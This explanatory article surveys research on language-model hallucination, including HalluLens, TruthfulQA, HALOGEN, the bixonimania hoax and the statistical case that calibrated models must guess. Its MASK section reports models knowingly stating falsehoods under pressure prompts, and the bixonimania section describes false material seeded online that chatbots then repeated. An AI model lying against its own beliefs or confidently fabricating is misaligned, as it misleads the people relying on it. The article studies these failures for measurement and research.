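# Hallucination in language models: fabricated facts, non-existent entities and the HalluLens benchmark

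## Grounding, hallucination and confabulation: the terms

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Hallucination is the usual name for a statement it writes that neither its training data nor the text it has been given supports. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. No such shop exists, but the model replies that Storyhouse is known for its unique collections of novels. HalluLens is a benchmark, a standard procedure for testing and scoring models, developed at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It includes questions like this one to measure how often models describe things that do not exist.

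The reply lacks grounding. A statement is grounded if a source the model had access to supports it. Bang and colleagues use a separate term, factuality, for whether the statement is true.

### What a model has to go on

A model can draw on its parameters and on its prompt. The parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its predictions. Developers set them mainly in *pretraining*, when they run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the numbers so that it predicts the next word better. The finished model cannot look things up in those texts, though it can reproduce some passages word for word. In *post-training*, developers adjust the same numbers further, using example conversations and ratings of the model's answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The training data contain nothing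 later than a certain date, the *knowledge cutoff*. A model with a cutoff of September 2023 cannot have learned the result of any 2024 election from them.

The prompt is all the input the model has as it writes: the user's question, the conversation so far, any document the user has pasted in, and any passages a search tool has fetched. Developers call the use of fetched passages retrieval-augmented generation. It can make up for gaps in the parameters if the search finds the right passages and the output keeps to them.

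In the Storyhouse case, the prompt contained only a name, a city and the word "bookstore", and the training data could contain nothing about a shop that does not exist. The model's output would fit almost any bookshop.

Storyhouse is an item from a *closed-book test*, in which the model answers from its parameters alone, with no documents and no search. The right response to it is *abstention*, which means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge. HalluLens and several other benchmarks call this "refusal" in the names of their metrics, which is confusing because the same word commonly describes a model that declines to help with something harmful. A large test produces thousands of free-text replies, too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a second language model, the *judge model*, grade them. Bang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's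 own models, as the judge for their short factual questions. It classified each reply by whether it abstained and, if not, whether it agreed with a reference answer. Judge models also make errors, which make a benchmark's scores less accurate.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

Bang and colleagues sort hallucinations by the source that the output fails to match. An *extrinsic hallucination* is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input text neither supports nor refutes. The novels at Storyhouse are an example. An *intrinsic hallucination* is output that the text in the prompt contradicts or does not support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on using a model's attention patterns to tell the two kinds apart, gives an example of the intrinsic kind. The supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model writes 1998. Although 1998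 is correct, the output is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text.

HalluLens's definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination overlap. If a summary adds a detail that the article never mentions, the detail is intrinsic because it is "not supported" by the input, but it could also be extrinsic because the input neither supports nor refutes it. In practice, the label depends on the task. An unsupported addition counts as intrinsic if the model was supposed to work from a document. If it had no document, its output can only be checked against its training data, which outsiders seldom have. Bang and colleagues get around this by using Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and invented names, about which there was nothing to learn.

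These terms are older than chatbots, and "hallucination" first described something desirable. In computer vision around 2000, it meant generating plausible extra pixels to sharpen a blurry photograph. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces how the word then became negative. Later vision researchers applied it to objects that a captioning or detection system reported but that were not in the picture. By 2017, machine translation researchers were complaining of fluent output that had nothing to do with the input sentence, and this came to be called hallucination too.

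The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination came from research on summarisation. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any part of a summary that the source document did not support as a hallucination. Their worked example is a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called his rival Sadiq Khan the "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination because Khan and the office are both in the article, but the system combined them wrongly. Another system renamed the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. A third system added the year of the election, 2016, which is correct but still extrinsic because the article does not give it. The BBC journalist's own one-sentence summary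 also included the year, so it too contains a hallucination under this definition.

The definition did not require hallucinations to be false, but they usually were. Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist, and had three trained annotators mark up every summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false.

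*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination to dialogue, question answering, translation and other tasks. Its definition of hallucination, generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", became the standard one. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic because it contradicts the source. If the summary of an article about COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has begun clinical trials, and the article doesn't mention China, the addition is extrinsic, whether or not it is true. The survey also explains that the term comes from psychology, where a hallucination is a perception that feels real but has no stimulus. Hallucinated text similarly seems to be based on real context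 and is hard to spot at first glance.

This scheme is hard to apply to chatbots, because a user who asks a bare question provides no source for the answer to be faithful to. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) kept the older definitions and treated the prompt, with any retrieved passages, as the source. Read literally, those definitions make a correct answer to a trivia question an extrinsic hallucination, since nothing in the prompt confirms it. By contrast, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that recent work on language models had come to use the word "hallucination" only for non-factual statements and unverifiable inventions.

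HalluLens, which shares Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung as authors with the survey, kept the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but defines the extrinsic kind against the training data. Ji and colleagues had counted it as hallucination when a model recited a real person's telephone number from its training data, because the input did not contain the number. Under the HalluLens definition, that output is a serious privacy failure but not an extrinsic hallucination, since the training data support it.

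Both senses of "extrinsic" remain in use. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses the older one, in which the addition may well be true, while *The Map of Misbelief*, published a month later, uses the newer. Researchers don't agree on "hallucination" itself either. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 definitions from fourteen databases and found no consistent meaning among them. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from a model's expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so. Kim and colleagues themselves use the word for any confident wrong answer, regardless of what the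 model's sources contained. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

### Confabulation

In medicine, confabulation is the production of false memories that fill gaps in real ones. It is most common in conditions with severe memory loss, such as dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that patients typically believe what they say, and that the invented episodes tend to fit coherently into the rest of their lives. For a language model, the word means filling a gap in knowledge with invented detail, without intent to deceive. HalluLens uses the term in passing to describe the Storyhouse reply.

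Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for "confabulation" over "hallucination". A hallucination is a sensory experience, and a language model has no senses. A confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge and context, which fairly describes a model completing a text from learned patterns. They concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. They also claim that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, which is harder to accept because a patient who confabulates sincerely believes a false memory. De Boer and colleagues are more guarded. They see a resemblance in observable behaviour, since both patients and models fill gaps coherently, but deny any shared mechanism because a language model has no memories of life events. They would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which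 sometimes transcribes words during silence or background noise, because this is closer to hearing voices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation" among twelve risks in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and mentions "hallucination" and "fabrication" only as colloquial equivalents. NIST's definition is much wider than the clinical one. It covers any confidently stated false content, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same context. By this definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data is confabulating. De Boer and colleagues exclude that case because the model is misinformed and there was no gap to fill.

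A footnote in the NIST document reports the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to a machine. It does not mention that "confabulation" is open to the same complaint. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper largely favourable to the term, acknowledges this and calls both "hallucination" and "confabulation" "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), writing from a department of psychiatry in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, object that "AI hallucination" stigmatises people who have hallucinations, and propose "AI misinformation". Changing to "confabulation" does not obviously help, because, as Maleki and colleagues point out, it has its own connections to mental illness. They lean towards "fabrication", and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred that word. But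 "fabrication" suggests a fabricator, which is what NIST's commenters disliked about it. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject even the everyday phrase that these systems "make up" facts, which Smith and colleagues use to explain what a model does. No proposed term has escaped the objection, and "hallucination" and "confabulation" persist mostly because everyone already knows roughly what they refer to.

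Researchers need a precise definition of "confabulation" to measure it, and their definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the term only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it only for nearly the opposite, a confident error that persists through every rephrasing of the question and every change of settings they try. If an equivalent wording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion" instead. Their example is a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use the same question as an example of what makes ChatGPT confabulate.

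## How fabrication differs from repeating a falsehood, being out of date and lying

A language model may state something false because it invented the statement, learned it from a mistaken text, or learned it while it was still true. The prompt may also push the model to write something false, even though it answers a plain question correctly. These cases look alike to the reader. Bang and colleagues built HalluLens on the view that they are different problems, and that "hallucination" should refer only to output that departs from the model's own sources.

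### Support and truth

Bang and colleagues need an outside authority on the truth to test an answer for factuality, but only the model's own sources to test it for hallucination. They argue that people may disagree about which authority to trust, whereas a model's sources are fixed. They do not count a controversial claim as a hallucination if something in the training data supports it.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Bang and colleagues illustrate this with questions about the Summer Olympics, as they stood in December 2024:

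| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's sources support it** | The Games held in 2021 took place in Tokyo. | A model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent host. |
| **The model's sources do not support it** | The user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document places them. The model answers Paris. | The model names Cape Town as the most recent host. |

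The bottom row contains the hallucinations, and the right-hand column contains the factual errors. Tokyo was the correct answer until the summer of 2024, when it became wrong even though the model had not changed. Cape Town has never hosted the Games, so no accurate source could have given it as the answer.

The Paris answer counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the supplied document. Many users would prefer it to "Mars", and Bang and colleagues accept that developers have to decide, for each application, whether following the source or being right matters more. The knowledge cutoff is irrelevant here. The International Olympic Committee chose Paris in 2017 to host the 2024 Games, so a model with a cutoff of September 2023 had almost certainly trained on texts about the plan. It could not have learned that the Games went ahead on schedule, and the Tokyo Games had been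 postponed by a year, but "Paris" would still have been a well-supported answer. The cutoff does matter for a question about who won the men's 100 metres in Paris. A model with the same cutoff that named Noah Lyles would be right, but it would be guessing, although with good reason, since he had won the world title in August 2023.

The terminology for true but unsupported output is confusing. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark on Persian idioms and proverbs, follows Bendahman and colleagues in calling it a "factual hallucination". But Huang and colleagues (2023), in a widely cited survey, use "factuality hallucination" for output that is factually wrong.

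### Misconceptions learned from people

TruthfulQA (Lin and colleagues, 2022) consists of 817 questions, many of them on subjects about which people are commonly mistaken, such as what happens if you wake a sleepwalker. The popular wrong answers appear in the human writing that models are trained on, and the benchmark measures how readily a model repeats them. Larger models usually do better on tests of knowledge, but on TruthfulQA they did worse at first. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on honesty in language models, attributes this to larger models repeating misconceptions more often. The trend later reversed with still larger models.

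Bang and colleagues call TruthfulQA a factuality benchmark because a model that repeats a myth is reproducing its training data. Many of the questions are also time-sensitive, so the correct answer can change after a model's training cutoff. Surveys, however, often list TruthfulQA as a test of hallucination.

Bang and colleagues also audited TruthfulQA using Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Most researchers score TruthfulQA by a multiple-choice method called MC1. For each answer on a fixed list, the tester adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to its words, then treats the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. The model doesn't write an answer itself. MC1 marked Llama wrong on more than 200 items, about a quarter of the set, where it could have been factually correct. Bang and colleagues suspect that tone is part of the reason, because a wrong option worded the way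 the model usually writes can score higher than a correct option that isn't.

Some of the reference answers are doubtful. According to one, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, but published studies dispute this. For a question about which Asian countries have legal weed, the reference answer is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. The question doesn't mention recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out. A model that named Thailand during that period would have lost the point because the answer key was out of date. The key also accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer to some questions.

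The figure of 200 is a rough estimate. The auditors let Llama answer at length, although the original test allowed one or two sentences, and a longer answer leaves more room for qualifications. Some of the disputed items also depend on how literally one reads the question. One question is what "WIKI" stands for. TruthfulQA's answer, that it doesn't stand for anything, and Llama's, that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki", are both right. But even if only a fraction of the 200 complaints are valid, a difference of a few points between two models on this benchmark means very little.

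### Bixonimania: a false claim with a source

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began publishing material about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented and blamed on blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and put two papers on a preprint server, a site that hosts research before peer review. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models.

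The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. Its abstract describes a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and reports a system that detects it with 92% accuracy. The results section describes this as "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser", is affiliated with a university that does not exist. The funding statement includes thanks to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, followed on 6 May and claimed to use an "r-BS design".

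Chatbots were describing the disease within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on a report in *Nature*, quotes answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers responded to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström found that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies, then bixonimania once she ruled those out. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that another AI tool gave the prevalence as 1 in 90,000. Human researchers also cited the work in a peer-reviewed paper that the journal later retracted.

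Under HalluLens's definition, a chatbot that took the disease from these papers made a factual error but did not hallucinate. Copilot's sentence would fit almost any disease name, so a model could have written it without a source, as in the Storyhouse case. The figure of 1 in 90,000 is much stronger evidence of copying, because it matches the planted paper and a model would be unlikely to produce it by chance. Asking the same chatbots about a second invented disease that no paper describes would show how many of the vaguer answers needed a source.

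Osmanovic Thunström traces the result to Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use as training data. A live web search more likely explains the earliest answers, because training and releasing a model takes months and the chatbots were describing the disease in the same month that the first paper appeared. If a search tool fetched the paper but passed the model only the abstract, which contains no sign of the joke, the model reported its source faithfully. A model that received the full text, including the admission that the paper was made up, and still presented the disease as real would have produced an intrinsic hallucination.

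The server withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its report. When Straight Arrow News questioned Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT that month, none suggested bixonimania for sore eyes or dark circles, and all three answered that the disease was not real when asked about it directly. By then, they could draw on press coverage of the hoax.

### Lying

A person who repeats a myth is lying only if they know it is false, and is otherwise mistaken. To apply this distinction to a language model, researchers need a way to establish what the model "believes". Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, developed a benchmark called MASK for this purpose. They define lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent of causing someone to believe the statement. They define a belief as an answer the model gives consistently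 when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood.

Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The testers first give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic task in which a false statement would be useful. They then ask it neutral questions about the same proposition three times, with two further indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. A judge model identifies which version of the proposition each reply states. If the neutral answers agree with one another and the reply under pressure contradicts them, that reply counts as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the model has "no belief" on that point, so its reply cannot count as a lie. The testers score accuracy separately by comparing the model's belief with the truth.

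The same invented number can therefore be a lie or a fabrication. Suppose two models, each drafting a press statement, put the 2020 poverty rate at 4%. One answers "about 11%" whenever someone asks it neutrally, so MASK scores its 4% as a lie. The other gives a different figure each time it is asked. It has no belief to contradict, so its 4% is a fabrication. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure prompt, one of which tests specifically for made-up or manipulated statistics. The others include prompts that ask the model to continue a draft containing falsehoods or tempt it to stand by a false statement it made earlier.

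Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available by early 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. They list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% of items for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and somewhat less honest (−0.60). Anyone judging honesty only by whether answers were true would have concluded that the larger models were more honest, which the MASK results do not support.

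MASK's measure of intent is weak. Ren and colleagues write scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but they do not check separately whether the model was trying to mislead. A model that drafts a misleading press release because the prompt asked for one might be better described as following instructions. They report that models acknowledged having lied when asked, which gives their reading some support, though these self-reports are also generated text. The judge model also makes mistakes. On 150 examples, the automatic procedure gave the same result as scoring with hand-assigned labels 86.4% of the time. But MASK separates lies from hallucinations mainly by comparing S with B, and that comparison doesn't depend on intent.

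### Objections to HalluLens's definition

Outsiders can rarely apply HalluLens's definition to an ordinary answer, because most developers keep their training data secret. HalluLens avoids this problem by testing only Wikipedia subjects and invented names, but most of what people ask about is neither. If a chatbot gives a false date for a local election, a tester can show that the date is wrong but usually cannot tell whether the model invented it or learned it from an inaccurate web page.

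The definition is also lenient, because Bang and colleagues do not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and web text supports many false claims. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical corpus in which accurate news reports give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy sites give it as Kenya. A model trained on that corpus could answer "Kenya" without hallucinating in HalluLens's sense, even if the correct reports vastly outnumbered the false ones.

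Several definitions of hallucination are based at least partly on whether the output is true. Huang and colleagues define it as plausible but non-factual content, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). They separate factual errors from "faithfulness" errors, which cover departures from the instructions or context and failures of logic. Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide hallucinations into output that conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output, or with established facts. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods. Under any of these definitions, both the stale answer about Tokyo and a chatbot's confident account of bixonimania can count as hallucinations.

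Bang and colleagues reply that these definitions group together problems with different remedies. Developers can reduce invention by training a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge, but this teaches it no new facts. A search tool can correct an outdated answer such as Tokyo. It would not have protected against bixonimania, where searching probably caused the error and the chatbot needed a better way to judge sources. These differences are a good reason to record the two kinds of error separately, but a weaker basis for deciding which of them to call "hallucination".

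*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) offers a way around the dispute. It defines hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of a world, in a form the user can observe, and requires researchers to state which world they mean and which source takes priority when sources conflict. The answer "Tokyo" is accurate if the world is that of September 2023, but a hallucination if it is that of December 2024. Scores from different benchmarks still wouldn't be comparable, but readers could see why they differ.

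### Tracing errors back to the training data

Ravichander and colleagues also define hallucination broadly, as any claim that conflicts with established knowledge or with the text supplied in the prompt. They also searched large collections of training text for the source of the errors. Their benchmark, HALOGEN, has 10,923 prompts covering nine kinds of task. Automatic checkers test the claims in each answer against a reference, such as the official index of Python packages for programming tasks. They gathered about 150,000 answers from 14 models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 4% for the software packages it used to 86% on yes-or-no questions that also required a justification.

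They sorted the errors they traced into three classes:

- **Failed recall (Type A):** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Wrong source (Type B):** the training data contained the false claim, or contained something that the model took out of context.
- **Fabrication (Type C):** the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

An error can belong to the first two classes at once, as in the Obama example. HalluLens would count failed recall and fabrication as hallucinations and treat a false claim copied from the training data as a factual error.

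Software packages gave the clearest evidence of wrong sources. Programs written by models often import packages of ready-made code, and sometimes they import one that isn't in the package index. Ravichander and colleagues searched text corpora for the names of these missing packages and found 21 of the 29 from Llama-3-70B and 13 of the 25 from GPT-4. They looked at some of the matching documents and found names that belonged to a file inside someone's own project, a discontinued package, or a function within a different package.

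These figures need some caution. Of the eight models compared, only OLMo had public training data. For the Llama models, Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web text, and for OpenAI's models they searched a similar collection, OpenWebText, without knowing how closely either matched the real training data. For OLMo they searched the actual training data and found 28 of 73 names (38%), so most of OLMo's non-existent packages had no exact match. A match also doesn't establish that the model copied the name from that document. Some of the names, such as "my_class" and "your_project_directory", are placeholders common in programming tutorials. Their use there doesn't imply that such packages exist, so these matches are weak support even by HalluLens's lenient standard.

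Failed recall was common in answers to questions about US senators. The models were asked whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but the models often named someone and gave that person the wrong education. When the Llama models did this, the C4 web corpus commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the right college. Models made similar mistakes even when the source was in the prompt. Of 100 unsupported statements that Ravichander and colleagues examined in summaries by the better-performing models, 83% misrepresented something in the article and 17% brought in an outside fact.

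Another task asked for an account of a famous meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and searched for documents that mentioned both people. They rarely found any, so the models probably had no source for the meetings. They classed a case as failed recall if the corpus gave both people's dates of birth and death alongside their names, and as fabrication if it lacked either person's dates. The meeting is invented in both cases, but in failed recall the training data contained the dates that would have ruled it out.

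## The mathematical argument that trained models will guess

Cleaner training data would not obviously prevent the errors that Ravichander and colleagues classed as fabrication, because no bad document caused them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a model trained on entirely true text will produce falsehoods, for statistical reasons already familiar from simpler kinds of machine learning. It also argues that post-training fails to remove the problem because most benchmarks give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, was at Georgia Tech. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, keeps the main theorems and adds an experiment.

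"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of its lead author, Adam Kalai, as a running example. In May 2025, Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The broader definition of hallucination hardly matters for the proof, which assumes that the training data contain nothing false. Any false answer is therefore also unsupported by the training data. The definition differs from HalluLens's only on correct guesses that the training data do not support, which HalluLens would count as hallucinations.

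### Turning a text generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that is bad at deciding whether a given statement is true must also make errors when generating statements, as long as its probabilities are roughly right overall. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained.

The argument starts with all the plausible statements a model might write, leaving out gibberish. Each one belongs either to V, the valid statements, or to E, the errors. For example, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" belong to V, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" belongs to E. The base model gives every statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E, which is the chance that a statement it generates is an error.

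A model could avoid all errors by writing "I don't know" every time or by reciting its training text word for word. But pretraining aims for a model whose probabilities match those of the kind of text it learned from, including examples it has not seen, and neither approach achieves this. The proof therefore has to show that doing reasonably well at pretraining's task leads to errors.

Kalai and colleagues define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are statements from the same distribution as the training text, so all of them are valid. The other half are picked uniformly at random from E, the set of possible errors. The base model itself can act as the classifier. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. The share of test items labeled incorrectly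 is err_iiv. Random guessing would give an err_iiv of one half.

The theorem connects this to the rate at which the model generates falsehoods:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's rate of false output.
- err_iiv is its error rate as a classifier.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
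- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the 1/|E| threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof is short. If the classifier mislabels a false statement as valid, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there, which accounts for the factor of 2.

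The classifier can also mislabel a true statement as an error. Suppose that true statements below the threshold make up 30% of the training distribution. They then make up 15% of the test, and mislabeling them adds 30 percentage points to 2·err_iiv. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of its own output must also fall below the threshold. Most of that output must be false, because at most |V| true statements fall below the threshold and none has a probability above 1/|E|.

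### The bound for a birthday

Take one person whose birthday never came up in training, and leave "I don't know" aside for a moment. There is one right date and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones. A model with nothing to go on gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is correct about the half of the test that consists of wrong dates and mistaken about the other half, so err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives

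err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364, or 99.725%.

The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%, so the bound is almost exact here. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, |V| is 2 and the middle term is still only about half a percentage point.

Now suppose the model gives all its probability to 3 July, which is wrong. It errs every time, but its δ is 1, so the bound falls to zero. The theorem guarantees a minimum error rate only for models whose probabilities are roughly right overall, so it doesn't show how often an overconfident model is wrong.

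The general version of the theorem covers answers to prompts and uses the largest number of valid answers that any prompt has and the smallest number of wrong answers. Neither version depends on the model writing one word at a time or on any particular architecture. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common explanation that a model fabricates because it has started a sentence it cannot finish correctly, such as "Adam Kalai was born on".

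### Why a base model is calibrated

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The theorem requires only a match at a single threshold, which is a much weaker condition. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability meets it.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero by minimising a loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to its training text. Suppose the probability of every statement above the threshold is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to total 1. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, either a slight increase or a slight decrease in s will therefore lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

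Some direct evidence supports this. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the match was much worse. Multiple-choice questions have only a few possible answers, so the plots are weaker evidence about free text.

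The calibration has to apply to whole statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, points out that calibration on single words or word-pieces means little, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Older trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated word by word, but hallucination was not a major problem for them.

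### Facts that appear once

The bound is useful only if we can estimate how badly a model would do at Is-It-Valid. Kalai and Vempala had found a way to do this for what they call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. Their estimate uses a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species. By Good and Turing's estimate, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. The reason is that a butterfly picked at random from the 100 has a 20% chance of being the only one of its species, and so of being new to a collection made up of the other 99.

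Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 repeat the birthdays of a few dozen celebrities, and each of the other 200 is the only mention of someone's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The *singleton rate*, the share of statements whose fact appears only once, is 20%. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same kind of text would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training set. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

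The 200 one-off birthdays are used to estimate how many birthdays the model has never seen, and the proof places the unavoidable errors among those unseen birthdays. The model may have memorised all 200. Training cannot depend on a date that is missing from the training data, so the missing dates can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. On average, the classifier does no better than a coin toss on them. The theorem doubles this error rate of one half, which gives an error rate close to the whole unseen share.

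The 20% figure is also rounded up. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, a million examples would guarantee an error rate of only about 8%. A hundred million would guarantee about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen and, for anyone else, picks a date at random or abstains, in the proportions found in the training distribution.

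Kalai and Vempala's first version had no prompts or abstentions, and it assumed that each training document contained at most one fact and that every fact was true. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" answers. Its theorem shows that putting more examples of "I don't know" into the training text does not solve the problem. For example, people who write down a birthday usually know it. A calibrated model learns how often texts of this kind give a date, and gives dates just as often for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

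For facts that the training data repeat many times, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is near zero and so is the guaranteed minimum. Models rarely get these facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala likewise found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, which follow a rule. According to Kalai and colleagues, a follow-up experiment by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the predicted relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

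### Errors that the singleton rate does not predict

Fabricated references do not fit this pattern. Few references should be singletons, because academics list their publications on personal pages, CVs and preprint servers, and other papers cite them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in the *Nature* version. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so the mismatch does not contradict it, but something else must cause most of these errors.

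They suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store such information, less reliable than a simple database of titles. In learning theory this is a "poor model" error, where the model cannot represent the right answer well or has not been fitted well to the data. Letter counting is a clearer case. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

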